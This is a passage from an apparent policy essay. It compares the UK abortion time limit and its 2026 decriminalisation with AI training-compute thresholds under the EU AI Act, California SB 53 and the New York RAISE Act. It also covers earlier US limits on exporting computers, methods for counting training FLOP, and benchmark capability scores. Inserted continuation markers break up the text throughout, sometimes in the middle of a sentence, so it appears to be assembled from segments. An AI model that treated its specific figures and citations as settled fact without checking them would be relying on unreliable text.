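Campaigners soon used the new figures. In 2024 Caroline Ansell, a Conservative MP, proposed an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill that would have lowered the limit to 22 weeks. The Prime Minister called a general election before MPs could vote on the amendment, and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved. Doctors' organisations did not support a lower limit, and the British Maternal and Fetal Medicine Society published the letter to MPs opposing it.

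After 2019, doctors changed how they treated premature babies, but their professional bodies did not ask Parliament to change the abortion limit to match. In 1990, by contrast, supporters of a reduction could cite the Royal College's advice.

### Removing women from the criminal law

In committee on the same Criminal Justice Bill, the Labour MP Jess Phillips argued for a change in the other direction, a clause under which a woman could commit no offence by ending her own pregnancy (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 78*). That clause was also lost with the bill, but it came back in the next Parliament.

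Abortion is a crime in England and Wales under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, but the Abortion Act protects people who follow its rules. A woman who took pills to end a pregnancy after 24 weeks could therefore be prosecuted unless she met one of the grounds for a later abortion. Tonia Antoniazzi, the Labour MP who proposed the new clause, said police had investigated more than 100 women in five years, including some who had had natural miscarriages or stillbirths (CBS News, *Women in U.K. are getting automatic pardons for past abortion convictions*, 2026).

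MPs debated the clause decriminalising abortion for women in June 2025. The Government stayed neutral, and a minister said it would not stand in the way if the House wanted change (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The clause passed by 379 votes to 137 (DESIblitz, *Abortion Decriminalised for Women in England and Wales*). In March 2026 opponents in the Lords tried to remove it and lost by 185 votes to 148. They also lost, by 191 to 119, an attempt to make women attend an appointment in person before receiving abortion pills. Both Lords counts come from *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), published by the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, which opposed the change.

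The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and section 241 took effect the same day. It provides that "no offence is committed by a woman acting in relation to her own pregnancy", whether under the 1861 Act, the Infant Life (Preservation) Act 1929 or any other abortion law. Section 242 pardons women already convicted, and the Government began issuing these pardons automatically in November. The offences still exist for everyone else, although CBS describes the reform as a repeal of part of the 1861 Act.

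In December 2026 the law in England and Wales is therefore as follows:

- The rules for doctors are unchanged, with a limit of 23 weeks and 6 days on the main ground and no limit in weeks on the other three.
- A doctor or anyone else who ends a pregnancy outside these rules can still face prosecution.
- A woman who ends her own pregnancy commits no offence at any stage.

Both sides have described this accurately but stressed different parts of it. EMJ's *Women Can No Longer Be Prosecuted for Abortion in England and Wales* (2026), written for medical staff, emphasises that the rules on when and how they may carry out abortions have not changed. The Catholic Herald's *New abortion law removes criminal liability at any stage of pregnancy* (2026) emphasises a government assessment confirming that women cannot be prosecuted for an abortion at any stage of pregnancy.

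Section 241 does not extend to Scotland, where the Abortion Act's 24-week limit continues to apply. In Northern Ireland, Parliament repealed the relevant parts of the 1861 Act in 2019, as the University of Strathclyde's *The abortion decriminalisation amendments at Westminster* explains. Ministers then had to write new rules for the region, which the 1967 Act had never covered. They allowed abortion without conditions up to 12 weeks and on health grounds up to 24. They could have chosen any number for the second limit, but they copied the one already used in Great Britain.

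### Whether the law is out of date

The simplest criticism of the limit is that viability now comes earlier in pregnancy and Parliament hasn't lowered the limit to match. Whether viability does come earlier depends on what Parliament meant by the word in 1990, which it never specified. The table applies three possible meanings to the survival figures. The second and third rows are based on babies admitted to intensive care in 1995 and babies given active care in the 2019 estimates.

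| If the limit should fall where... | In 1995 | On recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| any babies survive | 22 weeks | 22 weeks |
| a third of treated babies survive, as at 24 weeks in 1995 | 24 weeks | Between 22 and 23 weeks |
| most treated babies survive | 25 weeks | 24 weeks |

Under the first meaning, 24 weeks was too late from the start. Under the last, it was a week too early in 1995 and is about right today. The limit was correct in the 1990s and is out of date now only under the meaning in the middle row. That meaning is also the most natural one to use when updating an old threshold, because it keeps the chance of survival at the limit the same. A legislature that used it would now choose a limit one to two weeks lower, though the survival rate at 22 weeks depends on how many babies doctors decide to treat.

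The outlook at 24 weeks when Parliament chose that limit was no better than the outlook at 23 weeks is now. In EPICure, 67% of babies admitted at 24 weeks died, and 21 of the 73 survivors assessed at age six (29%) had a severe disability. A baby who receives active care at 23 weeks now has a somewhat better chance of survival, and about the same risk of severe disability if it lives. Defenders of 24 weeks can argue that survival at 22 and 23 weeks is still too low, and disability too common, for those ages to count as viable. But anyone who rejects a limit of 23 weeks for that reason should probably have wanted a limit above 24 in 1990.

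Better neonatal care does not weaken the argument from women's access to care, which rests on the reasons women have later abortions. The Committee's evidence included a survey of 883 women who had abortions at 13 weeks or later. About two in five said they had taken a while to make up their minds, and nearly as many had not realised they were pregnant because their periods were irregular. Those who had abortions after 21 weeks were at least 18 weeks pregnant before they took a test. An MP who cares mostly about these women can therefore accept every new survival figure and still vote for 24 weeks.

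Access alone can't explain the number either, because a limit of 26 or 28 weeks would help more women. All four alternatives proposed in 2008 were below 24 weeks. Concern for women has kept a majority from lowering the limit, while viability makes it hard to propose raising it, especially as survival at 24 weeks improves. The 2026 Act keeps the limit for doctors but removes criminal liability for women at every stage of pregnancy, including the weeks when most babies would survive.

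## What AI compute thresholds say and who can change them

Only an Act of Parliament can change the 24-week limit. Lawmakers expected AI compute thresholds to become outdated much faster than that limit, and several planned for revision from the start. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or national governments object. In California, officials review the threshold every year, but only the legislature can change it.

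### The EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. These duties include keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), it qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors judge with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

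Under Article 52, a company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* points out that a company should know this before training ends, because it allocates the computing in advance. The company can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so the company might submit test results showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the heavier duties apply.

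The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed.

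Providers of systemic-risk models must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic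 about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The likeness to the 28-week presumption

The EU rule works like the Infant Life (Preservation) Act 1929, in which the 28-week figure only determined who had to prove whether a child was capable of being born alive. The EU's stricter rules apply to models with high-impact capabilities, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold only determines when a provider has to argue that its model lacks them. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still come under the stricter rules, and one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can be exempt.

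Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) puts a model that matches the best models in the stricter category, even if it is below the compute threshold and the Commission has not yet designated it. Its developer would face a milder version of the uncertainty that doctors faced over abortions before 28 weeks.

The two laws differ in who decides. A criminal court would have heard a doctor's defence but could not have changed the 28-week limit. The Commission hears the provider's argument, enforces the duties and can also change the compute threshold. The EU presumption is also harder to rebut, at least on paper, because the provider has to show that its model is an exception.

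An outdated threshold does less damage when it creates a presumption than when it sets a fixed limit. If 10^25 is too low, developers of unremarkable models have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. If it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models and designate them one at a time. Either way, models can still be classified correctly, with extra work. But the procedure suits a handful of unusual cases. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. If most of their providers had a good case for exemption, exemptions would no longer be unusual.

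### The American threshold at 10^26

The 10^26 figure came from an executive order President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more compute than that to report their plans, security and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

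Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The order's own numbers applied only until the Secretary first defined those conditions. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in 2024 but never completed it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president could create or abolish the thresholds without a vote in Congress.

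California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who advised lawmakers to include a way to change both the values of thresholds and the quantities they measure.

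Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

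New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, partly by adding the same $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

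Both state laws use compute as part of a definition, which makes them more like the 24-week limit than the 28-week presumption. In California, a developer cannot get a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations exempted by showing that it is harmless, and officials cannot designate a model that took 8 × 10^25 as a frontier model because it is powerful. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

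| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models |
| Legal form | Presumption | Fixed definition | Fixed definition | Fixed trigger for reporting |
| Further conditions | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate models below the number | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Revenue above $500 million | None for most models |
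| Who can change the number | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Legislature, with yearly advice from officials | Legislature | Commerce Secretary |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No longer in force |

### How the EU can change its number

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. A delegated act lets the Commission amend parts of an EU law without a new full legislative procedure. The power covers thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" of the article, although paragraph 1 contains no number.

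In Article 51(3), "shall" makes revision compulsory, but "when necessary" leaves room to dispute when the duty arises. In a question-and-answer page of March 2025, the European Commission used a weaker verb, writing that it "may update the threshold" so that the threshold continues to "single out the most advanced models". An earlier dispute about chemicals suggests that a deadline would make the duty easier to enforce. An EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and pesticides, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government that wanted to sue over it would first have to persuade the judges that an update had become necessary.

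Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three ways to restrain the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates all of them in its new text of Article 97:

- Either institution can object to a delegated act within three months, which stops it from taking effect. Either can also extend this period by another three months.
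- Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, although delegated acts already in force survive.
- The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews itself for another five, unless either institution opposes the renewal.

If the Commission adopted a new threshold in early January 2027, it could take effect in early April, or in early July if Parliament or the Council wanted longer to consider it. It could take effect sooner if both announced they would not object. Before adopting the threshold, the Commission would need some weeks to consult national experts and the public.

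The Digital Omnibus, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, was an obvious occasion to change the threshold directly. It postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and amended other provisions, including Article 50 on labelling AI-generated content and Article 56 on codes of practice, but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025 but preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

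By April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and several governments wanted one, and it appears not to have adopted or proposed one since. Its *Article 51* page still lists 10^25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service last updated in October 2026, describes one set of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus.

### How the states can change theirs

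SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The stated aim is for the frontier model definition to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to act on them.

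The law also sets criteria for a good threshold. Developers should be able to work out before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds. It may recommend a different measure as well as a different number, because its task covers the whole definition.

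This arrangement delegates less than SB 1047, which would have let an agency set the threshold, and it is slower. If the department recommends a change at the start of 2027 and the legislature passes it that year in an ordinary bill, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028. That is still much shorter than the 18 years between British MPs' votes on the abortion limit. The annual report also gives legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the threshold, while the Abortion Act provides no such occasion for the abortion limit.

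New York sets its threshold in a statutory definition, so changing it would normally take another bill and the governor's signature. The amended Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and make rules, but the power to make rules under a law does not usually include the power to change its definitions.

### What a free vote adds

In 1980, some MPs proposed letting a minister lower a 24-week limit by order once a child born before 24 weeks had survived. That power would have been like the Commission's. Had Parliament adopted it along with the limit in 1990, a minister could have acted on the EPICure study, which found that two babies born at 22 weeks in 1995 had survived. The limit might then have fallen to 22 weeks within a few years, although the Commons voted against 22 weeks in 1990 and again in 2008.

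In those votes, MPs weighed survival and also the interests of women who sought abortions late. They chose among six numbers in one evening, and the public record shows how each of them voted. Members of the European Parliament have much less say over an EU delegated act. They can reject the Commission's number but cannot substitute their own, and under the EU treaties an objection needs a majority of all 720 members, including those who are absent. If nobody organises an objection, the new number becomes law without a vote.

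Legislators gain speed in return, but only if the Commission uses its power. The AI Act has been in force for 28 months, long enough for the Commission to have completed a delegated act several times over, but the threshold has not changed. Bertuzzi's 2026 report describes a conflict between adapting the rules to technology and keeping them predictable for companies. An official who can change the threshold at any time also has to choose when to do it, whereas a vote on a bill forces a decision on a particular day.

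The loss of democratic authority matters less for compute than it would for abortion. Moving the abortion limit changes which operations are crimes and, for some women, whether they can end a pregnancy at all, while moving the compute threshold changes which companies must test and report on their models. A provider that thinks the threshold is unfair in its case can ask for an exemption. Legislatures routinely leave such decisions to officials, and the case for doing so is strongest when legislators have already settled the aim and officials only have to decide how to achieve it.

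### Technical update or policy choice

EU law makes a similar distinction. The treaties allow the Commission to amend only "non-essential elements" of a law by delegated act. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that political choices belonging to the legislature are essential, so the legislature must make them itself. By giving the Commission the power to change the compute threshold, Parliament and the Council treated the number as non-essential.

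That would plainly be right for some revisions. Suppose the AI Act's stricter duties began at the capability of one named model. If better methods reduced the compute needed to reach that capability, the Commission could lower the threshold in proportion without changing the legislators' aim. The actual criterion, matching or exceeding the most advanced models, is harder to convert into FLOP because officials have to decide how many models count as the most advanced and how far behind the leader a model can be while still matching it. Depending on those decisions, they could defend a threshold that captured anywhere from three models to thirty.

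Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might call for a revision. Only algorithmic improvements change what a model at the threshold can do. Cheaper computing can still be relevant, because the leading companies use it to build better models, and the EU's criterion rises as those models improve. But an official who wanted to raise the threshold simply because too many companies had reached it could also cite cheaper hardware.

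Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold. He also said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach leading capabilities with less compute. The first fact is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, but Article 51(3) does not specify which should count for more. The law firm observed that a higher threshold would fit the Commission president's pledge to cut red tape, though there is no way to measure how much red tape is right.

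People who want a particular number often present it as an update. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers less capable models than the law "originally intended". This argument is fair if legislators meant to cover only a few leading models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, doubts that their intention was so definite. He argues that "systemic risk" is a flexible legal category that serves as a placeholder because so little is known about these models. If he is right, whoever sets the number also decides much of what the category means.

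A revision by the Commission would therefore be partly technical. It would be easiest to defend if the Commission stated how close a model has to be to the leading models, used test results to show which models meet that standard, and derived the threshold from those models. If the Commission instead started from the number of European companies it wanted to spare, the revision would be a policy choice, even if it arrived at the same figure.

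### The limit on exported computers

The United States has repeatedly revised a computing threshold before. During the 1990s and 2000s, it required exporters to get a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The limit applied to a computer's speed, whereas an AI compute threshold applies to the total arithmetic in a training run. Officials calculated the speed with a formula called composite theoretical performance and expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

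In the early 1990s the US Government counted any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. It raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994, and in October 1995 President Bill Clinton replaced the single threshold with separate rules for four tiers of countries. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while countries under embargo could buy almost none. The most disputed limits applied to the third tier, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Exports to these countries needed a licence above the following speeds.

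| Announced | Military buyers, in MTOPS | Civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. The president made each change without a vote in Congress. A legislature could hardly have passed new laws that often.

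After news broke in 1997 that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American computers without a licence, Congress used the defence authorization act for 1998 to require exporters to notify the Government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold similar machines, what military uses computers between the old and new limits might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

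This gave Congress less power than the EU institutions have over a delegated act. A single chamber could not stop an increase. Congress would have had to pass a law during the waiting period, and it never did. The wait mainly delayed changes that almost everyone expected. In the autumn of 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the Government classed as a weapon, because it exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but the notification rule could not change until the following January. Congress soon shortened the wait to 60 days.

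The reports to Congress were meant to expose policy choices, but they did so poorly. The General Accounting Office, which audits the Government for Congress, found in 1999 that Clinton's report had not fully covered the questions in the law, and it made a similar criticism of George W. Bush's report in 2002. Both presidents relied heavily on the argument that fast computers were becoming too common to control. That was largely true, and engineers could document it with sales figures and product plans. But a 7,000-MTOPS machine was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as it had been in 1996. The increases reflected a judgement that the controls were no longer worth their cost to American companies, and the reports included much less about what buyers might do with the machines.

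Raising the limit also could not fix the flaws in the measure. By 2000 a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that exceeded it. The General Accounting Office concluded that year that the system had become ineffective. The formula also gave high scores to the chips in everyday computers, so each new generation of office machines approached a limit meant for supercomputers.

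In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new formula counts only high-precision floating-point operations and multiplies them by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors, common in scientific machines, and 0.3 for others. A vector supercomputer therefore scores three times as high as a cluster of ordinary chips with the same peak speed. Officials had raised the old limit five times in the seven years before they changed the formula. The change did not make it easier to control the sale of a cluster's parts one by one.

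## How training compute is measured, compared with viability

Doctors can date a pregnancy to within days, and most of the argument about viability is over what counts as survival. Training compute is harder to measure than gestational age. Engineers have two ways of counting it that can differ by a factor of two, and they disagree about which computation belongs in the total. They also have no settled measure of capability, the criterion for which compute is a proxy.

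### Two ways of counting

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, set out both methods in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. One method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve:

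*C* = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%.

Meta published unusually full details of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at full speed they would perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If they ran for 67 days at 40% utilisation, both illustrative figures, the total would be about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total depends heavily on utilisation. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates, but only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, would get anything from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

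The other method starts from the model and its training data. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more operations. That gives six in all:

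*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. All of Llama's parameters are active, but some models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, *N* is 40 billion.

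The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in the same passage, which increases with the passage's length. Meta mostly used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes this computation comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low.

That 6% is the difference between a short and a long version of the same method. The two methods, the hardware estimate and the formula, differed by more, a factor of about 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. Even when researchers had to guess some inputs, the two estimates usually agreed to within a factor of two.

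Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Near a threshold, that choice could decide whether the law applies. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold.

If regulators want only one estimate, the study favours the hardware method. This method counts all the computation on a developer's own chips, whatever the training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't show how much computation each technique used, or count work done on somebody else's chips. The formula can assign computation to each technique, but only for someone who knows the model's architecture and dataset size, which companies prefer to keep secret.

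How much a measurement error matters depends on how quickly the criterion changes with the proxy. An ultrasound scan is right to within a few days, but survival rises so steeply around 24 weeks that even a few days could be important. A factor-of-two error in training compute is proportionally much larger, but its importance is harder to judge. Researchers can predict fairly well how far a doubling of compute will lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do on a particular task.

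### What goes into the total

Both methods work only if the developer knows which computation to count. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. It excludes work whose results another developer could reuse.

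This test conflicts with the law over synthetic data, which is training material that other AI models have produced. The study would exclude the compute used to produce it, because a developer can store and reuse the text like a collection of books. But Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as the study acknowledges. Measuring that compute is still difficult in practice. A developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, or generate a hundred and keep one, so the same sentence in the final dataset could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute.

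In reinforcement learning, engineers have a model attempt tasks and adjust it to favour the attempts that succeed. The attempts can take far more computation than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The study would count both, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

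With distillation, the study would count the computation that the imitated model, or "teacher", uses to produce its answers, but not the computation used to train it. This sensibly avoids counting the same work many times, but it also means that part of the student model's ability comes from computation counted only in the teacher's total.

Measuring the training compute of a combined model requires a rule for which figures to add. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, trains two versions of it for another 1.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their parameters into one model. Under the study's method, the base counts once and both extensions count in full, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is over the EU threshold, although neither version exceeds it alone. But if a developer joins ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into a system that sends each token to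 a few of them, the method uses the largest single figure, 10^25, rather than the sum of 10^26, on the grounds that combining models this way adds little capability. The reasoning is plausible in both cases, but a reasonable person could have chosen differently.

Under the study's proposal, developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. This saves work and is no cruder than the measurements. But techniques that use little compute can matter. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained their Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, which another AI model had graded. This round of training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The average test score in the comparison that the study cites rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the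 compute for its R1 model on training after the main phase, which greatly improved the model's reasoning.

The computation a model uses to produce answers after release does not count. Users can often get better answers by paying for more of it, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try several times and keeping the best result. The study treats this as a matter for the model's users, not its developer. This is reasonable in a law about training, but it means that a model with a fixed training total can have different capabilities for two customers.

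The survival rate at 24 weeks in 1995 was 33% or 26%, depending on which babies researchers counted. Compute totals also vary with the counting rule. In abortion law, the ambiguity affects viability, the criterion behind the limit. Gestational age, the proxy for viability, has a settled counting convention that left the courts only a single day to argue about. The ambiguity in compute totals affects the number in the AI statute itself.

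### One score from many tests

The EU's stricter duties depend on high-impact capabilities, so in principle a regulator could test for those directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. It starts with a basket of benchmarks. Their example uses four: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard competition maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

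They apply principal component analysis to the scores of more than 30 models. This statistical technique finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. One number can replace several because the scores tend to rise together. For example, a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at programming too. In earlier research that they build on, three such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation in results.

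The weights turn each model's results into a single score. The regulator then chooses a reference model, whose score is the *c* used earlier, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example but leave the choice to the regulator because it depends on law, policy and risk. A statistical ranking of models can't determine where the duties should begin, just as survival rates couldn't determine where Parliament should set the abortion limit in 1990.

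To save effort, testers would skip the remaining benchmarks for a model that does badly on individual ones. An expert group would help to choose the tests, and the whole procedure would change every six months to keep up with the technology. Such frequent changes are hard to avoid because a test stops being informative once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that many benchmarks have already become obsolete. But the changes also make scores harder to compare over time. If the tests change between January and July, testers cannot tell whether a higher score in July reflects better models or easier questions unless they run some of the same models on both versions.

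A model's score on a fixed test still depends on how the tester words the question, what background the model receives and whether it may reason before answering. Erben and colleagues point out that failure is especially hard to interpret, since the model may have an ability that the tester did not bring out.

The best-known score of this kind, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale and has a margin of error. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A regulator with a cut-off of 155 could not be sure whether the model was above or below it.

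### Equal loss, different scores

Companies have recently published figures that can be used to check one link between compute and capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches in the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pachocki suggested that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits, and not pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

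Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with the company's own loss figures and a comparison against its internal version of Epoch's index. The figures below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and a fuller account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Lower losses and higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
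|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are OpenAI's and the last three are Anthropic's. Losses are not comparable between the two companies because each used its own data and units. The scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public form.

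Among OpenAI's models, loss did not track capability. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan thinks a low loss indicates roughly the minimum a model can do, but a high loss doesn't rule out strong capabilities.

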